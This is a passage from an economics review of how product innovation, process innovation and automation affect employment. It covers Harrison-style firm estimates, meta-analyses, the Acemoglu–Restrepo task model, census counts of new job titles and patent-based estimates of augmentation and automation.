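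The values of β near 1 depend on a statistical correction. A simple regression put β between 0.77 and 0.87 in manufacturing, which would mean that new products saved a good deal of labour. Harrison and colleagues argue that these figures are too low because sales data do not show whether a firm sold more units or charged more for each. They corrected for this with firms' own ratings of how much innovation had widened their product range. The correction is probably sound, because it passed their statistical tests and a deliberately doubtful alternative failed in several cases.

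They then used the estimates to divide up the growth of employment in manufacturing, in percentage points:

| | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising productivity in old products | −1.9 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
| Process innovation alone | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Old-product sales at firms with no new products | +4.8 | +6.0 | +12.2 | +9.0 |
| Sales of new products | +7.7 | +16.9 | +13.0 | +9.9 |
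| Change in old-product sales at the same firms | −2.1 | −8.9 | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Growth in employment | +8.3 | +5.9 | +14.2 | +6.6 |

Falling sales of the innovators' own older products cancelled about half of the gain from new ones in Germany and the United Kingdom, and just over a quarter in France. Some of those older products might have lost sales anyway, since a firm in a declining market has a strong reason to launch something new. Process innovation contributed little in any country, partly because only 7 to 12 percent of manufacturers had introduced a new process without a new product.

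Firms that introduced only a new process also increased their sales faster than firms that introduced nothing. In France, Germany and the United Kingdom, the difference implied a price elasticity of 1.4 to 1.5, high enough for the extra sales from lower prices to offset the labour saved. But this elasticity applies to a single firm that undercuts its rivals. If all the firms in an industry cut prices together, the industry would gain fewer customers.

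The survey years were a boom, when customers had money for new products. Dachs and colleagues (2017) applied the same model to manufacturers in 26 European countries from 1998 to 2010. The net effect of new products on employment was positive in every phase of the business cycle except recessions. In recessions, firms with new products still lost fewer jobs than other firms, but only among small and medium-sized firms. In *Employment, Innovation and Productivity*, Hall, Lotti and Mairesse applied a modified version of the model to Italian manufacturers from 1995 to 2003. They attributed half of employment growth to new products, net of the old sales they replaced, and half to old products. New products contributed somewhat less than in the other four countries.

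### Earlier and later studies of firms

The firm-level evidence goes back to *Employment and Technological Innovation* (Van Reenen, 1997), which followed 598 London-listed British manufacturers from 1976 to 1982 and matched their accounts to a database of innovations kept at the University of Sussex. Firms that innovated went on to employ more people, and the effect lasted several years. The effect remained when Van Reenen compared each firm with itself over time, so it can't be explained by the innovators having been better firms all along.

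Harrison and colleagues criticise Van Reenen's study because its database made it hard to separate product innovations from process innovations. When he tried to separate them, the effect of process innovations became negative but indistinguishable from zero. Harrison and colleagues estimate that his results, together with a later German study, imply that an innovation raises a firm's employment by about 5 percent in the long run, close to their own figure of 4.8 percent. In *Employment, Innovation and Union Bargaining Models*, which focused on unionised British firms, Van Reenen reported much larger effects of 9 to 12 percent in the short run and up to 40 percent in the long run. Because the estimates vary so much, the finding that innovation raises a firm's employment is more reliable than any estimate of how much.

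Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Solomon (2018), in *Technological Innovation and Employment in Derived Labour Demand Models*, pooled 570 estimates from 35 studies that used models like Van Reenen's. They found a small positive effect that varied widely. Ugur (2020), in *Innovation, Technology Adoption and Employment*, reports a median partial correlation of 0.036. A partial correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors such as wages and capital. Squaring 0.036 gives about 0.001, so in a typical estimate innovation accounts for about 0.1% of the differences in employment that the other factors don't explain. The effect tended to fade over time.

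The pooled results cast some doubt on the theory that new products create jobs and new processes destroy them. Researchers were more likely to publish estimates that fit this theory. After correcting for this bias, Ugur, Awaworyi and Solomon (2016) reported in a working-paper version that the two effects no longer matched the theory. The pattern may be weaker than economists believe, or many of the underlying studies may have measured the two kinds of innovation badly.

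*The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (Arenas Díaz, Guerrero and Heijs, 2024) pooled 313 estimates from 27 studies that used the Harrison model. The average β was 0.95. Correcting for selective publication lowered it to about 0.87, which means that new products needed about 13 percent less labour than old ones for the same sales. Part of that gap may come from the measurement problem that Harrison and colleagues corrected, since estimates of β were about 0.05 higher in studies that made a similar correction. The effect of process innovation alone varied widely, and its average was close to zero after correcting for selective publication.

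The consistently positive effect of new products on employment that Arenas Díaz and colleagues describe is a gross effect. β is bound to be positive as long as anybody works on the new product, so it doesn't show whether the firm gained jobs overall. That also depends on how much sales of its old products fell. At a β of 0.87, the firm in the example would grow by about 9 percent instead of 14. If sales of its old products had fallen by 30 percent instead of 15, it would have shrunk.

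### Jobs taken from competitors

A firm with a popular new product may also take customers from firms that have none. Harrison and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this business stealing took place by assuming that, without new products, innovators and their competitors would have grown at the same rate. They could not observe how much new products had enlarged the market, so they tried two extreme values. For German manufacturers with new products, whose sales grew by 16.5 percent, the results were these:

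| Source of sales growth, percentage points | New products did not enlarge the market | New products enlarged the market |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that would have happened anyway | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| New demand | 0 | 3.7 |
| Sales taken from competitors | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Across the four countries, the researchers concluded that business stealing accounted for at most a third of the net jobs created at firms with new products. The other two-thirds were not necessarily jobs that new products added to the industry. In the first column, new products added none, because the remaining growth would have happened without them. In the second column, new demand accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the net jobs at manufacturers with new products. The gain to the industry could therefore be anything from zero to somewhat over a third of those jobs, and the survey cannot narrow the range.

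The starting assumption could also be wrong in either direction. The table overstates business stealing if the innovators were better managed and would have grown faster than their competitors anyway, and understates it if they innovated because their old markets were shrinking. The survey left out start-ups that had grown from nothing and firms that had closed or merged, so it missed any competitors that a new product had put out of business. The calculation also covers only business stealing within an industry, so it would miss a case like smartphones replacing cameras, where one industry gained and another lost.

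Van Reenen found little direct job loss at firms when others in their industry innovated. This is some evidence against strong business stealing, in which innovators take many customers from their rivals. But rivals can also copy a successful product, and the jobs they gain by doing so could hide their earlier losses.

Studies of whole industries avoid this problem because one firm's gain at another's expense cancels out. In the French figures from the late 1980s, for example, product innovation raised employment at the sector level while process innovation reduced it. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report a similar result from Bogliacino and Pianta (2010), who studied industries in eight European countries from 1994 to 2004. Employment grew more where new products made up a larger share of sales and firms spent more on research, and less where more firms innovated to cut labour costs. A study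 of four German manufacturing industries found that patents and employment rose together in electronics and in medical and optical equipment, but not in chemicals or transport equipment.

These results support the view that new products create jobs beyond the firms that introduce them. But industries with growing demand attract both new products and new workers, so demand probably explains part of the link between the two.

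### When new products create few jobs

In the earlier example, the new product employed 300 people because its sales were 100 per worker. If they were 200 per worker, as they might be at a software company, its makers would hire only 150 people, while the industries that lost 20,000 in sales would still dismiss 200. Employment would fall by 50, at least until the new product's owners and suppliers spent their share of the revenue. A popular and profitable new product can therefore reduce employment if it replaces things that took more labour to make.

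Jobs can also disappear at the firms that buy the product. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cite a study of Spanish manufacturing from 2005 to 2015, in which new products from supplier industries reduced employment at the firms those industries supplied, mainly among less-skilled workers. Autor and Salomons, by contrast, found that industries hired more people when their suppliers became more productive. Both results can be true, because a cheaper input helps a firm sell more, whereas a new machine may replace its workers.

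Finally, the jobs may be in another country. If the new product in the example is an import, all 300 of its jobs are abroad, while most of the 200 lost jobs may be at home. Even a product designed by a domestic firm can move work abroad if it needs parts that the firm's usual suppliers cannot make. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that Simonetti and colleagues (2000) compared the United States, Italy, France and Japan from 1965 to 1993 and found that new products clearly created jobs only in the United States, then the technological leader. A country that mostly buys other countries' inventions may gain fewer jobs from them, though four countries are too few to establish a rule.

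### How many people work in new industries

One way to judge whether new products create much work is to count the people employed in new industries. Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey identified such industries by comparing successive versions of the official US industry classification. They estimated that in 2010 only about 0.5 percent of the US labour force, or roughly 770,000 people, worked in industries that had first appeared in the 2000s, such as online auctions and video streaming. This estimate does not subtract the jobs that these industries displaced, such as those in video rental shops.

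The estimate understates the overall effect of new products and services on jobs because it counts only workers in new industries. A factory that switches from ordinary phones to smartphones stays in the same industry, so its workers don't count, and neither do people in new kinds of job at hospitals or banks. Statisticians also take time to recognise a new industry. A decade is a short time for an industry to grow, and American car makers employed very few people ten years after the first one opened. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that new industries quickly absorbed many of the workers that older ones laid off during those years.

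Later counts on the same basis are hard to find, and AI companies are especially hard to count because the 2022 edition of the US classification has no separate category for firms that develop AI models. Their employees appear under older headings such as software publishing. Such firms would need about 850,000 American employees to reach 0.5 percent of today's US labour force. The nearest to direct evidence is a study by Damioli and colleagues (2024), cited by Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, which found that AI inventions patented by firms between 2000 and 2016 had a moderately positive effect on employment. The study ends before the spread of chatbots and AI agents, and it does not rule out job losses at competitors or at firms that bought the technology.

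## Automated tasks and new tasks

New kinds of work also appear in centuries-old industries. A shirt company may sell much the same shirts as before but now employ people to design them on computers and study its customers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known modern version of the compensation theory around changes like this. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) sets out their full model, and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) simplifies it and applies it to the United States since 1947.

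### A range of tasks

In the model, making a product takes a range of tasks. For a shirt, these include design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. The tasks run from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best, and their numbers go from N − 1 to N, so the range always has a length of 1. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where each task takes a fixed share of total spending,

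labour share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40. People then do 60 percent of the tasks and receive 60 percent of the value produced. The table shows what happens when I or N rises by 0.05.

| | Tasks done by machines | Tasks done by people | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 60% |
| I rises (automation) | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 1 | 55% |
| N rises (new tasks) | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.05 | 65% |
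| Both rise | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 60% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labour demand by the total wage bill, which is the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. If an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 percent, the wage bill is 60. Automation then cuts their share to, say, 55 percent, which is the displacement effect. But firms automate a task only if a machine does it more cheaply, so output also rises and demand grows for the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Output has to rise by about 9 percent to keep the wage bill at 60. If it rises by less, labour demand falls even though the economy has become more productive.

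New tasks always raise labour demand, because they increase both output and workers' share of it. The increase in workers' share is called the reinstatement effect. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019) gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians but created work for web designers and search engine optimisers. For simplicity, the table drops the oldest tasks as new ones arrive, but the results are much the same if the old tasks remain.

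The model does not determine how a change in the wage bill divides between jobs and pay. Automating a task also does not always eliminate a job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) point out that when a tool automates only a few of an occupation's tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest, which softens the fall in demand for their labour and may even reverse it. They contrast software that handles economists' expense reports with the automatic telephone exchange, which sharply reduced the demand for operators.

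### Where the older channels fit

The productivity effect combines the channels of lower prices and higher incomes. Labour demand rises further if customers' spending moves to industries where workers receive a larger share of the value produced. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect. The 2018 model includes capital accumulation, which corresponds to Ricardo's argument that owners save and invest their gains. The reinstatement effect is closest to the channel of new products, although old products can also give rise to new tasks.

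In the 2018 model, as in Wicksell's example, lower wages make automation less profitable. Wages and the cost of capital also influence whether researchers work on automating tasks or inventing new ones. The model does not include machine-building as a separate source of jobs.

### So-so technologies

Automation is most likely to harm workers when it saves firms very little, because it displaces as many people as a much more productive machine would but adds much less to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are just good enough for firms to adopt "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff but has a reputation for poor quality.

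If the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, their formula for the productivity effect reduces in the simplest case to

growth in output = share of tasks automated × ln(cost with people ÷ cost with machines)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The next table applies the formula to the automation of 5 percent of all tasks, starting from a wage bill of 60. The last column assumes instead that firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged price.

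| Cost saved on each automated task | Output, same capital | Wage bill, same capital | Wage bill after capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.5 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| 30% | 101.8 | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| 80% | 108.4 | 59.6 | 69.0 |
| 90% | 112.2 | 61.7 | 73.3 |

If the amount of capital stays the same, the wage bill falls unless the machines save more than about 82 percent of the cost, which few technologies do. But once firms have added all the machines that are worth having, the wage bill is higher than before in every row, though workers still receive only 55 percent of output. So if all workers were interchangeable, so-so technologies would reduce labour demand only until enough capital had accumulated, and the model gives no fixed time for that.

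However, workers are not interchangeable, so the harm can be permanent. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) divides workers into skilled and unskilled, and assumes that firms can always make more capital at a fixed cost. When machines take over unskilled tasks, skilled workers' pay rises, but unskilled workers' pay falls if the cost saving from automation is small.

The saving also depends on how much the displaced workers earned. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this could explain why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

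The same researchers' later work on the United States indicates that high pay can also lead firms to automate jobs when doing so makes the economy worse off. According to MIT's *Study*, a news article about that work, firms have often automated the jobs of people who earned more than others with similar qualifications, with little gain in productivity. Suppose a worker earns 30 in one factory but would earn and produce only 24 elsewhere. A machine that costs 28 saves the factory 2, but the economy spends 28 to free a worker who produces 24, so it is 4 worse off.

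### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

Nobody records which tasks machines take over across an entire economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore inferred it from each industry's labour share, in these steps:

1. They took the wage bill of the private sector and divided it by the population, so that population growth would not count as higher labour demand.
2. They used growth in GDP per person as the productivity effect.
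3. They calculated the effect of shifts between industries with different labour shares.
4. For each industry, they estimated how much the labour share should have changed because of changes in wages and the cost of capital.
5. They attributed the rest of the change in the labour share to tasks. If it was negative over a five-year period, they counted it as displacement, and if it was positive, as reinstatement.

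Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, a drop of 5 percent, while wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, after an adjustment for productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between labour and capital, so the higher wages alone should have raised the labour share by (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 0.8 percent. The unexplained drop is therefore 5.8 percent, which they would count as displacement.

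They applied the method to 43 industries before 1987 and 61 afterwards, and weighted each by its part of the national wage bill:

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.40 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Remainder | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Growth in wage bill per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Until 1987, displacement and reinstatement cancelled out, and the wage bill grew about as fast as output. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, which reduced labour demand by about 10 percent over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labour demand by about 30 percent. The wage bill per person still rose by almost half over the whole period, but hardly at all after 2000.

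Growth in the wage bill slowed by 1.17 percentage points. Slower productivity growth accounted for 0.86 points of this, and the changing balance of tasks for only 0.34. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, because new tasks also raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it. They say they cannot fully explain why the balance changed, but they suggest possible causes, including US taxes that favour equipment over employees, the influence of large technology companies with small workforces, and a decline in government support for research.

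The 2020 paper used a similar method but left out farming, mining, and oil and gas, where labour shares swing with commodity prices. In the remaining 44 industries, displacement was somewhat lower, at 0.55 percent a year from 1987 to 2016. If each automated task became 30 percent cheaper, that much displacement would have raised total factor productivity by only about 0.11 percent a year, so machines can take over much work without making the economy much richer.

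Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared these estimates with each industry's relative demand for graduates, measured as spending on college-educated workers relative to high-school-educated ones. After 1987, this demand grew about 8 percent more in industries with 10 percent more displacement, and about 7 percent more in those with 10 percent more reinstatement. Before 1987, more reinstatement went with lower relative demand for graduates. The new tasks of the post-war decades seem to have suited people without degrees, whereas later ones mostly went to graduates. An unskilled worker displaced in 1995 could therefore expect less help from new tasks than one displaced in 1955, even if there were just as many of them.

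### The mechanisation of American farms

In the nineteenth century, new work more than made up for a large displacement of farm labour. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour in the decades after 1850, labour's share of the value produced on American farms fell from 33 percent to 17 percent. Farming was then about a third of the economy, yet total demand for labour grew.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give two reasons. First, production and employment moved from farming to industry, which paid out a much larger share of its value added in wages. Wages later made up 17 percent of value added in farming and about 55 percent in industry. Second, the wage share within industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. They interpret this rise as a sign of new tasks, which fits the growth of factory jobs in farm equipment and cotton milling, and later of clerical work.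 After 1987, American production moved from manufacturing to services, but the two had similar labour shares, so the move added little to labour demand.

The farm figures count wages but not what farmers earned by working their own land. Including an estimate of those earnings raises labour's share of farm income in the early 1900s from 18 percent to between 45 and 55 percent, and halves the gap with the rest of the economy. The move to industry would still have raised labour demand, but by less. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the fall in labour's share on farms is real, because owners' share of farm income stayed roughly constant.

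### What else changes the labour share

The method attributes any otherwise unexplained change in the labour share to tasks. Displacement and reinstatement were nearly equal before 1987, but this is less informative than it looks. Whenever labour shares are stable on average, falls in some industries roughly match rises in others, whether they come from new technology or from random errors in the data. Averaging over five years reduces such errors but does not remove them. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used yearly changes instead, both effects were larger, although displacement still grew and reinstatement still weakened after 1987.

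The split between the two effects also depends on the assumption that an industry does not automate and add tasks in the same five years. If automation lowers an industry's labour share by 3 percent and new tasks raise it by 2 percent, the method records displacement of 1 percent and no reinstatement. The published figures are therefore minimums, if the rest of the method is right. Dividing the economy into more industries should raise both figures, because less displacement and reinstatement cancel out within each industry. The change from 43 industries to 61 could therefore explain some of the increase in displacement, but not the drop in reinstatement. Neither problem affects the net figure of −0.35 percent a year.

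Market power is a more serious problem because it does affect the net figure. Suppose a firm produces output worth 100 and pays 60 in wages. It then faces less competition and raises its prices, so the same output is worth 110. Its labour share falls from 60 to about 55 percent, although no machine has taken over a worker's task. The method would record most of that fall as displacement. Something similar happens if customers switch to large firms with low labour shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that changes in firms' mark-ups or in their power to hold down wages could distort the results, and left both for later work.

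They compared their estimates with more direct evidence. Between 1987 and 2017, tasks shifted further away from labour in industries that installed more robots or had started with more routine jobs, and further towards labour in industries with more new job titles or newly emerging tasks. Market power alone would not obviously produce this pattern. But each measure alone explains only 8 to 18 percent of the differences between industries, so much of the variation may have other causes. Large firms may also both automate more and face less competition, which would make it hard to separate automation from market power as explanations.

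Industries that faced more competition from Chinese goods did not show a larger shift against labour, but industries that bought more of their inputs abroad did. This is because a task that moves to another country looks the same in the figures as one that a machine takes over. Accounting for inputs bought abroad left the link between robots and the shift against labour largely unchanged.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether labour shares could have moved because machines or workers became better at all the tasks they already did, without any tasks shifting between them. For this to explain the movements, total factor productivity would have had to grow several times faster than it did. This is good evidence against that explanation, but not against market power, which can lower the labour share without any technical progress.

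The result also held with other elasticities of substitution and with the income of the self-employed included. The timing matches what Autor and Salomons found for the 1980s, but their study depends on measured labour shares too, so it can't rule out the same confusion with market power.

### Whether a falling labour share lowers pay

Economists have recently questioned what a falling labour share means for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that shifts between industries hardly affected labour demand after 1987. Goos and van't Klooster (2026) extended their model to several sectors and found that this effect was small because large changes in consumer demand happened to offset one another. They conclude that technical progress, including AI, need not lower the labour share forever. The changes in demand have not raised it so far, but they may not keep offsetting one another.

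Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labour share usually means higher pay. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest average wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above this level, automation raises wages even as it reduces workers' share, because output grows by more than enough to offset the reduction. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that its fall accounted for about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

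The proof is sound, but the estimates are doubtful. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, close to their US estimate of 0.92, their formula becomes

percentage change in pay when the labour share rises by 1 percent = 1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour of work)

With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, the formula gives about −2.3, so a lower labour share raises pay. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars, as 0.25, changes the result to about +1.8, so a lower labour share reduces pay. The effect on wages should not depend on the unit, but it does here because the formula assumes that technologies with different labour shares are equally productive at exactly one unit of capital per hour, and the choice of unit is arbitrary.

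The argument also requires competitive markets. Autor and Kausik write that if market power lowers the labour share, they would expect wages to fall too. Whether American workers gained or lost therefore depends partly on how much of the decline in the labour share came from automation, which the labour share alone cannot show.

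## How much work is in new kinds of job

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the arrival of new tasks from changes in labour shares, which can also reflect market power. Job titles are more direct evidence. The US census index of occupations listed wind turbine technicians in 2010 but not in 2000, probably because a new kind of work had appeared. Economists call employment in such recently added titles "new work", and have estimated how many people do it and what causes it.

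### Finding new titles in the census

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Census staff sort the answers using an index of about 30,000 titles, grouped into several hundred broader occupations. When the same unfamiliar answer keeps appearing, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find the added titles in *New Frontiers*. They excluded titles that merely reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer", since the index already listed "software developer".

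"Fingernail technician" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Neither was an entirely new activity. Nail care had grown from a niche into a sizeable trade, and solar electricians do an old trade with new equipment. A title can also be added long after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950.

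The index does not show how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that workers in an occupation are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. On this assumption, about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles introduced after 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

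### Why this is not a count of jobs gained

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and ten titles, and the Census Bureau adds ten more for specialties within it. The method then counts 500 people as doing new work, even if all 1,000 still do what they did before. Something like this happened to ironworkers in 2000, when the index divided them into specialties such as road construction and reinforcing bars, plus a leftover category for everyone else. The 2024 study counted even the leftover category as new. Employers also relabel jobs. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, describes many of the AI-related titles in job adverts in early 2026 as familiar jobs in new language.

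Even when a new title describes a really new job, it counts only toward the gross gain in work. The Census Bureau rarely deletes old titles, so the index does not measure how much work has disappeared. If a country lost half its jobs, all of them in old titles, the share of employment in new work would double without any new jobs being added.

Many new job titles also have little to do with technology. Sommelier, drama therapist and conference planner reflect changes in taste and income. Autor and colleagues estimated that an occupation gained about 1.8 percent more new titles when the changing ages of the population raised demand for it by 10 percent. This helps explain new titles among practical nurses, waiters and housekeepers. Occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles after 1990, but not in the two decades before, when there was little such competition.

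Counts of new job titles miss new work done under an old title. A secretary in 2000 did very different work from a secretary in 1950. Atalay and colleagues, cited in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), studied newspaper job adverts from 1950 to 2000 and found that much of the shift from routine to analytical and interactive work took place within job titles.

### Counting the workers directly

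The same four economists later tested the assumption that workers are spread evenly across titles. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), they took workers' confidential written survey answers from 2011 to 2023 and matched each to the closest title in the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers held titles introduced since 1970, compared with 32.8 percent under the older method.

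The error varied by occupation. The older method put 45 percent of sales workers in new titles, but the direct count found 7 percent. For technicians, both methods gave about 39 percent. For health services, the older method gave 43 percent, which was too low compared with the direct count of 54 percent.

The direct count is probably too low. A solar installer who writes only "electrician" would match an old title, and the researchers deliberately required a closer match for new titles than for old ones. They also reclassified leftover categories, such as the one for ironworkers, as old work. Still, the gap is large. If the 60 percent figure is too high in the same proportion, the true share of work in titles introduced after 1940 is about a third. This is only a rough estimate, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to attract workers.

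The error seems worst for job titles only a few years old. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used data from the 2024 study to calculate new work decade by decade. By their figures, 9.7 percent of American labour in 1940 was in titles added during the 1930s. Autor and colleagues found only 2.6 percent in such titles when they looked at what people had written on their 1940 census forms.

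### Estimates for single decades

The idea of counting new job titles came from Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009), published in a journal in 2011. Lin compared the 1965, 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of jobs, and then the 1990 and 2000 census indexes. He used official lists of renamed titles to exclude jobs that had only been renamed, including 310 from the 1991 edition. That left 1,152 new titles out of 12,695 in 1977, 830 out of 12,741 in 1991, and 840 out of 30,900 in 2000.

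Esposito and Zhang report the resulting employment shares next to those they calculated from the 2024 study's data:

| Share of employment in recently added titles | Lin | From the 2024 study's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.5% | not reported |
| 1990 | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| 2018 | not covered | 9.9% (since 2000) |

Lin's figures are far below 60 percent mainly because each covers only ten to fourteen years of additions. In Lin's series, new work fell by almost half in the 1990s, while in the other it tripled. The Census Bureau barely updated its index in 1990, so many titles from the 1980s probably entered in 2000 instead. For the 1980s and 1990s combined, the total is about 13 percent in Lin's series and 15 percent in the other. This total is therefore more reliable than any apparent boom or slump in a single decade.

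### Patents that extend work and patents that replace it

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They represented each text as a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together, which allows a computer to measure how similar two texts are even if they share few words. They made two comparisons:

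- Augmentation: they compared patents with the job titles listed under each occupation, which roughly describe what it produces. They linked a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to workers in personal appearance.
- Automation: they compared patents with descriptions of the tasks that workers perform, taken from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. They linked a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor to mail handlers.

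They kept the most similar 15 percent of pairs and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a patent for securing data augments the work of computer scientists and automates the work of office machine operators.

These categories do not match the distinction between product and process innovation. For example, one of the automation patents, linked to laundry and dry-cleaning workers, is for a wash-and-wear coat. The coat is a new product, but it reduces the need for these workers.

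Occupations with many augmentation patents usually also have many automation patents. The correlation between the two was 0.63 before 1980 and 0.74 afterwards. The estimates therefore rely on occupations where the two diverge. Elevator operators and typesetters faced much more automation than augmentation before 1980, while industrial engineers saw much more augmentation than automation after 1980. Part of the overlap may arise because the text comparison does not always distinguish the two kinds of patent.

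### Using old breakthroughs to identify cause

Growing demand can bring both patents and jobs to an occupation, just as it brings both new products and workers to an industry. To address this, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents of the previous five years but resemble those of the next ten. They counted the top tenth in each decade as breakthroughs. A field with 10 percent more breakthroughs had about 4 percent more patents two decades later. A burst of ordinary patents did not predict later breakthroughs, so breakthroughs were not just appearing in fields that were already producing many patents.

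They then used breakthroughs from twenty years earlier to predict how many augmentation and automation patents each occupation would face, and measured how jobs responded to those predicted numbers. They used old breakthroughs because demand in the 1990s cannot have caused a breakthrough in the 1970s. The method can still go wrong if the old breakthroughs affected jobs other than through the later patents, for instance by leading universities to train more people for the occupation.

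These are the estimated effects over a decade for an occupation with 10 percent more patents of each kind:

| | Augmentation patents | Automation patents |
|---|---|---|
| New titles | +2.0% | no clear effect |
| Employment | +0.36% | −0.42% |
| Wage bill | +0.40% | −0.34% |
| Wage bill, adjusted for who works there | +0.44% | −0.39% |

The last row corrects for changes in the workforce. Shrinking occupations tend to keep their experienced, better-paid workers, which makes average pay look higher than it is. After the correction, augmentation raises the wage bill slightly more than it raises employment, so pay per worker also rises a little.

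The number of patents varies enormously between occupations, so even these small effects can add up. With ten times as many augmentation patents, an occupation would gain about 9 percent more jobs per decade, and with ten times as many automation patents, it would lose about 9 percent. Simple comparisons that don't use breakthroughs give much smaller effects on employment. In those, 10 percent more augmentation patents goes with a 0.14 percent gain, and 10 percent more automation patents with a 0.10 percent loss. Autor and colleagues think these figures are too small because of errors in measuring exposure.

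The main limitation for the compensation theory is that the employment estimates compare occupations within the same industry. If an industry replaced ten clerks with software developers, the estimates would look similar whether it hired five developers, ten or fifteen, although total employment would fall, stay the same or rise. The estimates show that innovation can both create and destroy demand for labour, but not which effect is larger across the whole economy. They also leave out jobs that automation creates elsewhere. Autor and colleagues mention a contrasting result from Mann and Püttmann (2023), who found that service employment grew faster in American regions exposed to more automation patents.

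The Second World War provides better evidence that new kinds of job can appear alongside rising employment. The US government paid for large new factories in some counties and not others. Autor and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that employment grew faster in the chosen counties between 1940 and 1950. The share of workers in new job titles was no different from that in similar counties in 1940, but was 0.35 percentage points higher by 1950. Most of the extra new work was in titles linked to technology, but government demand brought it to those counties.

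### From the middle of the pay scale to the ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. After 1980, much less of it appeared in production, clerical work, construction and transport. Autor and colleagues found that for college graduates, new professional work made up for this decline. For people with no more than a high-school education, the new work that replaced it was mostly in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest amount in professional occupations.

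The direct counts confirm the shift, but they also suggest a simpler explanation for much of it:

| Percent | All workers, 1950 | Workers in new titles, 1950 | All workers, 2011–2023 | Workers in new titles, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and clerical | 43 | 42 | 21 | 18 |
| Professional and managerial | 14 | 15 | 38 | 41 |
| Personal and health services | 7 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Technicians | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

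New work moved into the professions largely because the workforce did. Professionals today are no more likely than the average worker to have a new job title, but technicians and health-service workers are. The table can't show what caused the move, though, since new professional work may be one reason the professions grew.

Workers in job titles introduced since 1970 earn about 1.8 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is 3.8 percent for titles linked to technology and 1 percent for the rest. It is almost 5 percent for titles added since 2000 but has disappeared for those added in the 1970s. The 2026 paper interprets this pattern as scarce expertise becoming common, although the latest titles may have been better paid from the start. Workers who choose new kinds of job may also be more capable in ways that the data do not record.

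### Whether the balance has worsened

Autor and colleagues repeated their employment estimates for each half of the period. The table again shows the effect of 10 percent more patents over a decade:

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, simple comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation, using breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation, simple comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
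| Automation, using breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

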